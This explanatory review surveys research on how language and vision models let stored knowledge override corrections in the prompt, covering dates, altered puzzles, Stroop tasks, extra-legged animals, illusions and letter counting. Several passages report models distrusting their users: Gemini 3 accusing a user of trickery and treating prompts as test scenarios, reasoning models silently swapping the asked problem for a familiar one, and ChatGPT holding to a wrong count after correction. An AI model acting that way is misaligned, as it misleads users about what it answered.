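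Reasoning had opposite effects in different models. When told to ignore the new meaning, GPT-5.5 still used it in 29% of translations without reasoning, but in none with reasoning. Under the other four introductions, its use of the new meaning stayed above 99%. Across all five introductions, reasoning raised use of the new meaning from 57% to 98.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 88% to 99.6% in Qwen3-32B. Even if every translation without the new meaning came from prompts that said to ignore it, the Qwen models with reasoning must have used it in at least 93% and 97% of translations for those prompts.

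So reasoning seems to make a model more consistent without guaranteeing that it follows the right instruction. The ambiguous prompt may partly explain the Qwen models' errors. It contained an instruction to ignore "any newly created lexical rule", followed by a statement that the word meant "apple", but it didn't identify that statement as one of the rules to ignore. A translator who doesn't want a particular meaning is safer leaving it out of the prompt.

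### How the two answers compete inside the model

In the simplest account, attention heads copy an answer from the prompt, feed-forward layers supply one learned in training, and the model outputs the one with the higher score. *ReDeEP*, a 2025 paper by Sun, Zang and colleagues, found evidence of both attention heads that lose information from the prompt and feed-forward layers that add too much stored knowledge. When Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to the models they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

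In 2024, Jin and colleagues extended this account by dividing the influential heads into *context heads*, which push the output towards the prompt, and *memory heads*, which push it towards stored facts. If each head had a fixed role, researchers could make a model more responsive to corrections by switching off its memory heads.

A head's role depends on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in the small model Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capital cities. They first used prompts in which a single sentence contradicted what the model had learned, and identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer. They then kept the question the same but replaced the sentence with a coherent passage making the same false claim. Removing one of the four heads now lowered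 the probability of the prompt's answer by 17 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 13.

The effects of removing heads aren't additive either. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, Gemma gave the memorised answer a probability of 3%. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%. Later heads take input from earlier ones, so removing one head can change what the others do.

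The residual stream as a whole may still show a simpler pattern. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) found a single direction in four model families that shifts whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also made models use the prompt more when they had to follow rules or read retrieved documents. This is compatible with heads that change roles, since different heads could push the stream in the same direction on different prompts.

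Another experiment suggests that using information in the prompt and recalling stored facts are partly separate processes. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) disturbed part of the residual stream in Qwen3-8B. On passages with swapped names, the model then preferred the passage's answer in 37% of cases, down from 88%. Its accuracy on stored facts barely changed, but this was tested using yes/no questions with no passage, which may be easier for a damaged network to answer.

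None of this looks much like encapsulation, since a more coherent passage, a clearer instruction or a different position can change which answer wins.

### A year the model can state but not use

The clearest persistent error concerns the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured which year models treat as current in two ways: by asking directly, and by giving them phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checking whether the next word was in the past tense. The current year implied by a model's grammar is the year at which "was" and "were" stop being more likely than "is", "are" and "will".

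The researchers then put a different year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. When they told a version of OLMo2-1B that it was 2058, it gave the year as 2058 but switched tense at 2030. They repeated this for every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched that year only 1.7% of the time, and the year implied by its grammar always fell between 2019 and 2030.

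Larger models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-9B always stated the right year, but its grammar matched that year only 1.1% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 53.3%. These figures count near misses as failures. The models also had to choose the verb immediately, and written reasoning might have helped them apply the date.

Editing the weights could correct either the year implied by the model's verb tenses or the year it states, but not both at once. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited the associations between years and tenses in OLMo2-1B, the year implied by its tenses moved to within six years of each target they tried, but when asked, the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023. The two answers apparently depend on different mechanisms, and the sentence in the prompt mainly affects one of them. A model that can correctly state the date may therefore still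 write as if it were another year.

### Models that doubted the date

Some models have refused to accept the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025 and wrote that it "refused to believe me that it is 2025", in a post quoted by The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024, that it had no internet access at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date and apologised once it could search the web.

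Karpathy's experience looks like distrust of the source, since the model accepted search results after rejecting the user's word. But search doesn't always remove the doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post by jefftk (2026), describes asking Gemini 3.0 Pro with web search in February 2026 who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had raised the suspicion that the news reports it found were satire or came from an alternate reality.

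On another question, the model treated the date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it with an imaginary scenario, so the correction had nearly the opposite of its intended effect. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which Gemini 3 treated a nonfiction article about recent events as fiction set in 2025 when asked to edit it.

These firsthand accounts all concern Gemini 3, and they don't show how often the problem occurs. One reader of jefftk's post guessed that the disbelief might be a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, which often involve strange claims about its situation. Gemini nearly always gave jefftk a reasonable answer in the end, so a test that scored only final answers would have missed most of the disbelief.

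## Familiar problems and pictures with one detail changed

Suppose a car arrives at a car park with infinitely many spaces, some of them empty. The attendant only has to point the driver to an empty space. But the question closely resembles a famous one about a *full* hotel with infinitely many rooms, where the manager makes space for a new guest by moving every guest along by one room. A model that tells all the drivers to move their cars has answered the hotel problem instead of the one in the prompt.

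The words "partly full" work like a correction because they are in the prompt and rule out the familiar answer. In cases like this, the prompt competes with a whole method of solution or a well-known picture, rather than with one stored answer as in conflicts over plain facts.

Infants make a simple version of this error. A baby who has found a toy under box A several times will often reach for A again after watching someone hide it under box B. In 2024, Pengrui Han, Peiyang Song and colleagues adapted this "A-not-B" test for language models. They showed the models several multiple-choice examples whose answer was always A, then a question whose answer was B, and the models often chose A. The habit in that test came from the prompt, while in the experiments below it mostly comes from training.

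### Known problems with a new condition

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems. It has 34 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, 50 from the hardest level of MATH-500, and 80 puzzles on ten themes. One puzzle mentions a rumour that one of 12 coins is heavier, states that all the coins are identical, and asks which is heavier. For the maths problems, GPT-4o-mini generated five new versions of each original, and o4-mini removed those that were invalid, unsolvable or too similar to the original. A person with mathematical training then checked the rest. Only 34 of the 450 AIME versions were kept.

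To separate misreading from persistence, Jang and colleagues used a *perception score*. GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether any part resembled a step in the correct solution. If it did, the response counted as having understood the problem. The main measure ignores all other responses:

accuracy when understood = right answers that pass the check / all answers that pass the check

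On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3% with extended reasoning off and 38.3% with it on. The share of responses that passed the check rose from 84% to 96%, so misreading can't explain the drop. With reasoning on, the model passed the check but still got the puzzle wrong in about 59% of attempts, compared with 22% with reasoning off.

The table gives the same measure for five pairs. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, and each of the other four pairs is one model with reasoning off and on.

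| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME, off | AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% | 46% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 66% | 52% | 55% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% | 59% | 50% |

Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini's puzzle score, so it doesn't necessarily cause this error. How a developer trains a model to reason probably matters. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

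The perception score is a weak comprehension check. A response can pass by including a step unrelated to the altered condition, or fail by taking a different valid route. The score also favours short answers. If the whole answer fits in 15 paragraphs, passing the check partly means having solved the problem. But Qwen3-32B's ordinary accuracy, which doesn't use the check, fell almost as steeply, from 68% to 37%.

 

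The maths results deserve less trust than the puzzle results. Of the six altered maths problems that the paper shows in full, three are faulty. The answer key for (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 accepts x = −1, which makes the denominator zero. Another key gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can equal 1/84. The third problem asks for the least value of *a* + *b* where *b* can be any number above 1, so there is no least value. Faulty keys penalise careful solvers most, so they may make reasoning models look worse than they are. The puzzles need almost no calculation, but they cover only ten themes.

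### Three ways back to the familiar problem

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning resembled the familiar solution. They converted each paragraph of the reasoning into a vector that represents its meaning and compared it with the solutions to the original and altered problems. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In responses with wrong answers, the share grew as the reasoning went on.

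They describe three patterns. In *interpretation overload*, the model keeps generating new readings of a plain statement and may settle on one that restores the familiar problem. A likely example is an altered version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which normally has a pair of rabbits and their offspring breed every month. In the altered version the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual series.

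In *input distrust*, the model treats part of the prompt as a mistake, such as a typo or a bad translation. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. When a prompt included the words "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", a model treated them as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

In *partial instruction attention*, the model uses only some of the conditions, usually the later or more noticeable ones. This may explain why models treated *z* as a complex number, as in the original AIME problem, when a modified version called it a positive real number.

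People do miscopy famous puzzles, and Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a typo is not wrong in itself. But a model can mention the possible typo and still answer the question as written, so replacing the question without telling the user is harder to defend.

### Hints and shorter reasoning

If distrust were the main cause, assuring the model that the text is correct should help a lot. Jang and colleagues inserted a statement into Qwen3-32B's responses that the problem contained no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions. They tried three versions, one for each pattern. On the altered AIME problems, the best version raised accuracy from 33% to 45%, and the others raised it to 38% and 41%. These figures have margins of 7 to 8 points, and picking the best of three tends to overstate the benefit. The hints did little harm on the original AIME problems, where accuracy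 went from 75% to between 74% and 81%.

Cutting the reasoning short helped more. When the model reached a token limit, the researchers added a sentence telling it that time was limited and it had to answer now. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 33% to 54% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 75% to 31% on the originals. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, it was 40% on the altered problems and 58% on the originals. Every limit they tried that improved accuracy on the altered problems reduced it on the originals, so a user would have to know in advance whether a problem had been altered.

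The gain supports the idea that long reasoning leads Qwen3-32B back to the familiar solution, because here the researchers changed the length themselves. But o4-mini did better with more reasoning, scoring 39% on the altered MATH-500 problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 53% at its highest.

### Colour words in the wrong ink

Reading is a habit too. In the Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, people see colour words printed in a different colour and have to name the colour of the ink. If the word BLUE is printed in red, the right answer is "red". People are slower than when the word and ink match, but they rarely get it wrong.

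Suketu Patel and colleagues gave models this task in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, a 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus, using pictures that contained between one and forty words. According to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, GPT-4o named the ink color correctly 91% of the time with five mismatched words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for forty words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025.

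The models named the colours almost perfectly when the pictures showed strings of the letter X instead of words, so length alone doesn't explain the collapse. Recognising the task didn't prevent errors either. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received only a picture of ten mismatched words, identified the Stroop task, and got three of the ten wrong.

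Patel argues that the cause is structural, because an instruction can inhibit the habit of reading in people, but attention in a transformer can impose only a "soft constraint" on it. The standard attention formula fits this description in one respect. It gives every earlier token a weight above zero, so the word's meaning can always have some influence on the answer.

However, a familiar meaning can influence a model without causing an error. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) built a text version of the task by giving familiar words new meanings. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". Wang compared the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", and repeated the test with neutral words such as "class" in place of "doctor". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, "forest" was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" after the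 neutral words. The old meaning of "doctor" cut that ratio to about 3,000, which still strongly favored "forest".

All 11 small open models that Wang tested showed this interference. On average, it cut the odds in favour of the new meaning by a factor of about 4 to 15. The cut was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. This is hard to explain by the design of attention, which stays the same while the interference shrinks.

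Wang's patching experiments also suggest that the model has to retain the right answer as well as suppress the familiar one. On prompts that gave a word the meaning of its opposite, copying activations from the neutral prompt at three positions restored nearly all of the right answer's lost advantage. When Wang took the activation for the new meaning from an unrelated prompt, the familiar answer still became less likely, but support for the new meaning fell even more.

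In other tests, interference also depended on the model and the question. *CogBattery* (2026) compared models with people on a text version of the Stroop task. When word and colour disagreed, accuracy fell from 93% to 56% in models and from 98% to 93% in people. The models' drop was 32 percentage points larger than people's overall, but only about 9 points larger in models with at least 27 billion parameters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that interference persisted in Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct across different wordings, but its size depended on how specific the question was. For example, "What color is the word in this image?" could mean the colour of the ink or the colour the word names.

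Patel and colleagues also say that models fail to increase their control as interference rises, but *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) found signs of such an adjustment. Like people, 12 of 13 models did better on a mismatched picture when the previous one was also mismatched. In a small model, disabling one group of internal features increased errors on mismatched pictures and barely affected the others. These results suggest that models have some means of handling conflict, though they don't refute the collapse on long lists.

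Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as passing. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) covers 4,410 questions, including Stroop pictures, and reaches the conclusion in its title. Patel accepts that models tend to solve the task perfectly when they run code, and that more training would probably let them handle longer lists. But Patel sees reasoning and code as ways of avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision to keep from reading. That objection is fair if the aim is to compare attention in people and machines, but someone who just wants the right colours can fix any error that goes away when the model writes out its reasoning or runs code.

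### Animals with an extra leg

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test using pictures with no words in them. The researchers used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They then asked five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, to count the legs. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures but were right only 2% of the time on the altered ones, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number. People could count the legs in the altered pictures almost perfectly after two seconds.

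The full test had seven kinds of picture, including flags with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece. Average accuracy was 17%. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. In repeated runs of two of the models, accuracy varied by less than a point, so the gain from double-checking is probably real, but the models still got about 80% of the questions wrong.

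Vo and colleagues tried stronger corrections on two of the models, using the animal pictures. They first added two labelled examples to the prompt, one of a normal animal and one of a five-legged animal. They then described the labels as verified, and finally added a warning that the animal being asked about had an unusual number of legs.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4.1, right | GPT-4.1, usual number | o4-mini, right | o4-mini, usual number |
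|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Labelled examples | 25% | 71% | 2% | 81% |
| Examples with verified labels | 24% | 73% | 3% | 78% |
| Verified examples and a warning | 61% | 30% | 8% | 13% |

After the warning, o4-mini nearly stopped giving the usual number. It had used the warning's content, in keeping with Pylyshyn's coherence condition, but in 79% of cases it replaced one wrong number with another. The warning mainly helped it give up the familiar answer, which is a separate step from counting the legs. Before that, o4-mini had sometimes questioned whether the examples were labeled correctly, another case of input distrust.

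GPT-4.1 may have improved partly by copying the example in the prompt, which had five legs. About three-quarters of the animals were five-legged mammals. The scores cover only altered animals, so they don't show whether, after the same warning, GPT-4.1 would also have said that a normal dog has five legs.

No prompt wording could correct the count if the extra leg was lost when the model's image encoder converted the picture into vectors. To check, Vo and colleagues trained a probe on these vectors from a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The probe could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The model itself said "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. The five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, which may have left other traces that helped the probe. But the probe did equally well on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, on which the model scored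 higher, at 66%.

At least in this case, then, the information seems to reach the language model, where stored knowledge outweighs it. Removing or changing the background raised the five main models' average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture from 17% to 38%. But stored knowledge can't be the whole cause. Vo and colleagues also made grids of shapes in which one cell broke the pattern. No model could have memorised these grids, yet 56% of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

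Training can fix errors that the instructions did not. Moondream-2B, a small model that its developers trained to count, got 74% of the animals right. When Vo and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it was new, and it scored 85% on the chess pieces but only 5% on the animals.

### Illusions that aren't there

The most direct comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from pictures that only resemble illusions. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) altered ten famous illusions so that they were no longer illusions. The Müller-Lyer lines were given very different lengths, and the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised most of the real illusions, but they also described most of the altered pictures as illusions. They sometimes described simple control pictures as illusions too.

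When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", these three models called all or nearly all of the fake illusions real. This shows how easily a false label can override a picture, but it isn't a failure to accept a correction, because the models followed the prompt. Vo and colleagues found a smaller effect, a 4.5-point drop in accuracy, when they wrote the name of the subject, such as "Ebbinghaus illusion", above their pictures.

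A model that gives the textbook answer to an illusion can seem to see better than a person does. It says that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, and they are. To find out whether it compared them, a tester has to change the lines:

| Picture | What a person sees | What a ruler shows | The textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lines with fins | Unequal | Equal | Equal |
| Clearly unequal lines with fins | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
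| Clearly unequal lines without fins | Unequal | Unequal | Doesn't apply |

The second picture can distinguish a model that measures the lines from one that remembers the answer, but the first can't. A person's error comes from processing the picture, so it changes when the picture does. If one line is twice as long as the other, nobody doubts which is longer. The textbook answer stays the same because it depends on recognising the figure, not on the length of the lines.

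In one sense the two errors are opposites. A person who knows the lines are equal still sees them as unequal, and Fodor's encapsulated modules are closed to stored knowledge in this way. A model that repeats the textbook answer is too strongly influenced by its stored knowledge of the figure, and gives that answer whatever the picture shows.

### One wrong answer, several causes

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, studied why models keep giving the old answer after the picture changes. Their test, VI-Probe, uses 27 classic illusions. Each has altered versions in which the usual answer is wrong, and matching pictures without the parts that create the illusion, such as the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion. For every picture, the researchers asked whether the two targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different. A model received credit only if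 it answered both questions correctly.

They then compared how much accuracy fell from original to altered pictures with and without the illusion pattern:

*R* = drop in accuracy on the illusions / drop in accuracy on the matching plain pictures

For GPT-5, *R* is 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97. The table shows four of the 15 models:

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Plain, original | Plain, altered | *R* |
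|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78% | 16% | 89% | 24% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's errors to *memory override*, in which the remembered answer replaces what the picture shows. GPT-5 detected about half of the changes in plain pictures but almost none when the illusion pattern was present. Its accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5% regardless of the size of the change. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy varied with the size of the change, which they interpret as competition between perception and memory. They attribute the Qwen models' errors to limits in visual processing, because these models often missed the changes even in plain pictures.

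The evidence for GPT-5 is the strongest of the three. An *R* near 1 only means that accuracy fell equally with and without the illusion pattern, so the evidence for competition in Claude depends mostly on how its accuracy varied with the size of the change. The distinction between Claude and Qwen is also weak, since Qwen3-VL-32B has almost the same *R* as Claude Opus 4.1. A model that already fails most of the original illusions, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B does, has little accuracy left to lose, which keeps its *R* low whatever the cause.

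For illusions of size, the researchers drew alignment marks or grids over the pictures, which should make two lengths easier to compare. In 13 of the 15 models, accuracy rose on the originals but fell on the altered versions. The marks may have made the pictures look more like textbook diagrams, which often include them.

Instructions had a much larger effect. When told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, GPT-5 gained 64 percentage points on the altered size illusions and lost 84 on the originals. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 21 and lost 18. GPT-5 would have scored about 10 points lower overall on an equal mix of the two, but its errors would have seemed correctable to someone who tested only the altered pictures.

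Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switches GPT-5 from memory to visual analysis, but it is then odd that the model failed on the originals, where the targets really are equal. It may have started to see the illusion as people do, or it may have switched its default answer from "same" to "different". With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one is enough to give the right one. That may also be why a similar instruction helped so little in Vo and colleagues' test, where most of the questions required a count. Giving GPT-5 the same instruction with the plain pictures, which contain no illusion, would help to settle the matter. If it were comparing the targets, it should recognise equal ones there.

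## Letter counting and other errors tied to tokens

In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer replaces text with numbers, so the model never receives the letters. But models still learn a good deal about spelling, and some of their miscounts have other causes, so a correction in words may help more than this explanation implies.

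### How "strawberry" reaches the model

GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the pieces as "str", "raw" and "berry", but that can't be right, since they spell "strrawberry", which has four r's. Tokenizers cut less familiar text into shorter pieces. In the inputs of *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks, tokens averaged about 3.2 characters in English but only 1.9 in a random string.

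A model can count letters without seeing them if it has learned what each token contains. It then only has to add:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that this works for any letter and any way of splitting the word into tokens. A tokenizer has a limited vocabulary, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token, but the proof doesn't show whether real models do.

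Three corrections that a user might try leave the model with quite different work to do:

| Added to the prompt | What changes in the input | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule: "Check every letter and count double letters twice" | Nothing in the word itself | Recall the spelling, then count |
| The count: "It has three r's" | The answer is now in the prompt | Copy it |
| The spelling: "s t r a w b e r r y" | Each letter gets its own token | Count the matches |

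The rule can help indirectly if it leads the model to spell the word out, because the letters then become separate tokens in its context, much as if the user had spelled it. Giving the model the count corrects that answer but doesn't help it count letters in other words.

No experiment seems to have compared these three corrections on the same words, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's. It still said three after it had spelled the word correctly several times and the user had told it that the answer was four. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so.

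By then the spelling and the count were both in the conversation, so the fact that tokens hide letters can't explain why the model kept answering three. Its earlier answers were there too, and they may have made it more likely to repeat itself. One video isn't enough to tell how common this is.

A remembered answer can also override letters that the model has just written. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints the reasoning of a model that was asked to count the r's in "strawberrry", with an extra r. The model listed the letters, found r at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and correctly concluded that there were four. It then suggested that the user might have meant "strawberry", spelled that out as well, and said that "strawberry" had two. Jang and colleagues would call the first mistake, doubting the user's spelling, input distrust. The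 second, the count of two, looks like a repeat of the popular wrong answer.

### Current models

"Strawberry" has become a poor test, so testers should use words that aren't already famous examples. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading chatbots answered the plain question correctly in November 2025, but slight variations, such as a misspelling or a made-up word, could still cause errors. Those examples came from a few attempts to fool the models, so they don't give an error rate. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question.

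The large tests cover older models, so it is hard to say how often the best models of late 2026 miscount the letters in an unfamiliar word. The best evidence on immediate answers is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which got 85 to 90% right in two studies. Conde and colleagues say that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, could solve the problem. Uzan and Pinter (2026) say in *CHARBENCH* that asking a model to spell the word or run code helps to some extent, but they tested neither.

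Writing things down should make counting easier. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies how reasoning improves counting, uses passages of 256 characters in which at most ten match any of three target characters. In one condition, the model has to give the total at once. In the other, it first lists the matching characters in order. Listing lets the model check for matches one character at a time and then count ten or fewer characters instead of 256.

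### Do tokens hide the letters?

Training can remove most miscounts without changing the tokenizer. Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many r's were in each of 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% wrong. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on different words with the right counts, its error rate on the original words fell to 0.74%.

Fine-tuning on r also cut the model's error rate for m, a letter it wasn't trained on, from 11.8% to 1.6%. Examples about r give almost no information about which tokens contain an m, so the model probably had that information already and learned to use it. For reasons that are unclear, the error rate for a barely fell, from 13.0% to 12.6%, and training on m didn't help with it either.

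Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for where models store this knowledge. A token's spelling never depends on context, so the obvious place is the token's *embedding*, the vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each on single tokens of five letters or more. After three examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9% perfectly.

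Probes trained on the embeddings were less accurate at identifying letters than the models were at spelling. In three of the four models, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell with each later letter, and the gap between probe and model widened. In Amber, even the first letter was hard to identify. The probes were fairly powerful, with three layers, because a simpler linear probe couldn't extract the letters at all.

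The missing letter information appears later in the network. Hiraoka and Inui trained probes on every layer to predict the next letter as the model spelled a word. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped in the middle, then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer, about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B. By the last layers, the probes predicted letters in every position almost perfectly.

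Some of that rise was inevitable, because the vectors came from the point where the model was about to write the letter, and the last layers have to contain whatever comes next. The finding about embeddings is more informative. It suggests that the model retrieves a spelling one letter at a time as it writes, and that it can't do this when it has to answer with a single number.

### What predicts a miscount

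If tokenization caused most counting errors, how a word is split into tokens should predict whether a model gets it wrong. Uzan and Pinter tested this with CharBench, which uses 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from real text. They asked seven models from 2024 and earlier four kinds of question and allowed only a number as the answer. The models were right 77% of the time when counting a given letter, 48% when counting the different letters in a word, 44% when finding a letter's first occurrence, and 32% when finding its last.

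The table shows how strongly four properties of a word correlated with a correct answer when the models counted a given letter. Zero means no relation, and a negative number means accuracy fell as the property increased.

| Property | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| How often the letter occurs | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Length of the word | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Characters per token | −0.08 | −0.14 |
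| Number of tokens | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The true count therefore predicts errors better than tokenization does, although it isn't a strong predictor. For GPT-4o, the correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in results. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception, with almost no relation between the count and its accuracy.

I would not read this as proof that tokenization is harmless.

Every word in the test reached the models as tokens, so the correlations compare different ways of splitting a word into tokens, not token input with letter input. The models also tended to undercount, which may partly explain why accuracy fell as the count rose. Most letters in a short word occur once, so a model that often answers "1" will score well until the true count rises. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell most steeply, but it still scored 72%, compared with 62% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

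Tokenization mattered more for questions about position. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter best predicted errors, with correlations of about −0.25. A long token seems to obscure the positions of its letters more than their identities.

Results on counting whole items also cast doubt on the usual explanation. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model was 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate at counting lists of random strings than lists whose items used about a quarter as many tokens. Qwen 32B also tended to give even numbers. When a list had 11 items of several words each, it answered 12 in 85% of cases. Neither the number of items nor the number of words explains that answer, so it looks like a learned way of responding.

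### The right count inside, the wrong count out

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) argues that small models compute the count and then override it. The researchers tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each with and without post-training. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. They took the most probable next token as the model's answer, so the models could not spell out the word or reason first.

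The models without post-training got about a third right, no better than guessing. Gemma and Qwen gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Post-training raised accuracy only to about 40%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe to read how often the letter occurred, and tested the probe on words that weren't in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were over 90% accurate for single tokens in the early layers and over 80% accurate at the last token of the word. Their accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The count was readable whether or not the model answered correctly.

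These probes may have relied partly on word length. A word has to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times, so a probe that can read only the word's length will still beat chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found this problem in its own tests of 16 models. At first, its probes beat predictions from simple properties of the word in only two models. When the researchers chose words and letters so that these properties did not predict the count, probes could read the count in at least 14. The April study used different words for training and testing, which stops a probe from memorising words but not from using their length. Models probably encode the count, but less clearly than figures of 80 or 90% suggest.

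The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. On about 100 wrong answers from each of two models, the researchers tracked this gap from layer to layer:

gap = probability of the answer given − probability of the right answer

The gap widened towards the end of the network. The last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, nearly all of the suppression came from the last feed-forward block. In Qwen, the last layer's attention heads contributed about as much as its feed-forward block.

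This result is hard to interpret because it covers only wrong answers. The right answer has to end up behind in every such case, and a widening gap doesn't show that it was ever ahead. Qwen outputs "1" for almost any word, so its last layer may favour "1" by default rather than target the correct count. That would hurt the right answer when the count is 2 or 3 and help it when the count is 1.

The patching experiments started with pairs of prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both. For example, "apple" contains one a and "ada" contains two. The researchers copied activations from the first prompt into the second and measured how much of the model's preference for the first prompt's answer returned:

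share restored = (patched − changed) / (original − changed)

Each term is the score of the first prompt's answer minus the average score of its main rivals. No attention head restored much of this preference. Most effects were below 5% and scattered over many layers, which suggests that the count reaches the end of the prompt by many weak routes. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B instead lowered the preference by 10 to 15%, as a suppressing component would.

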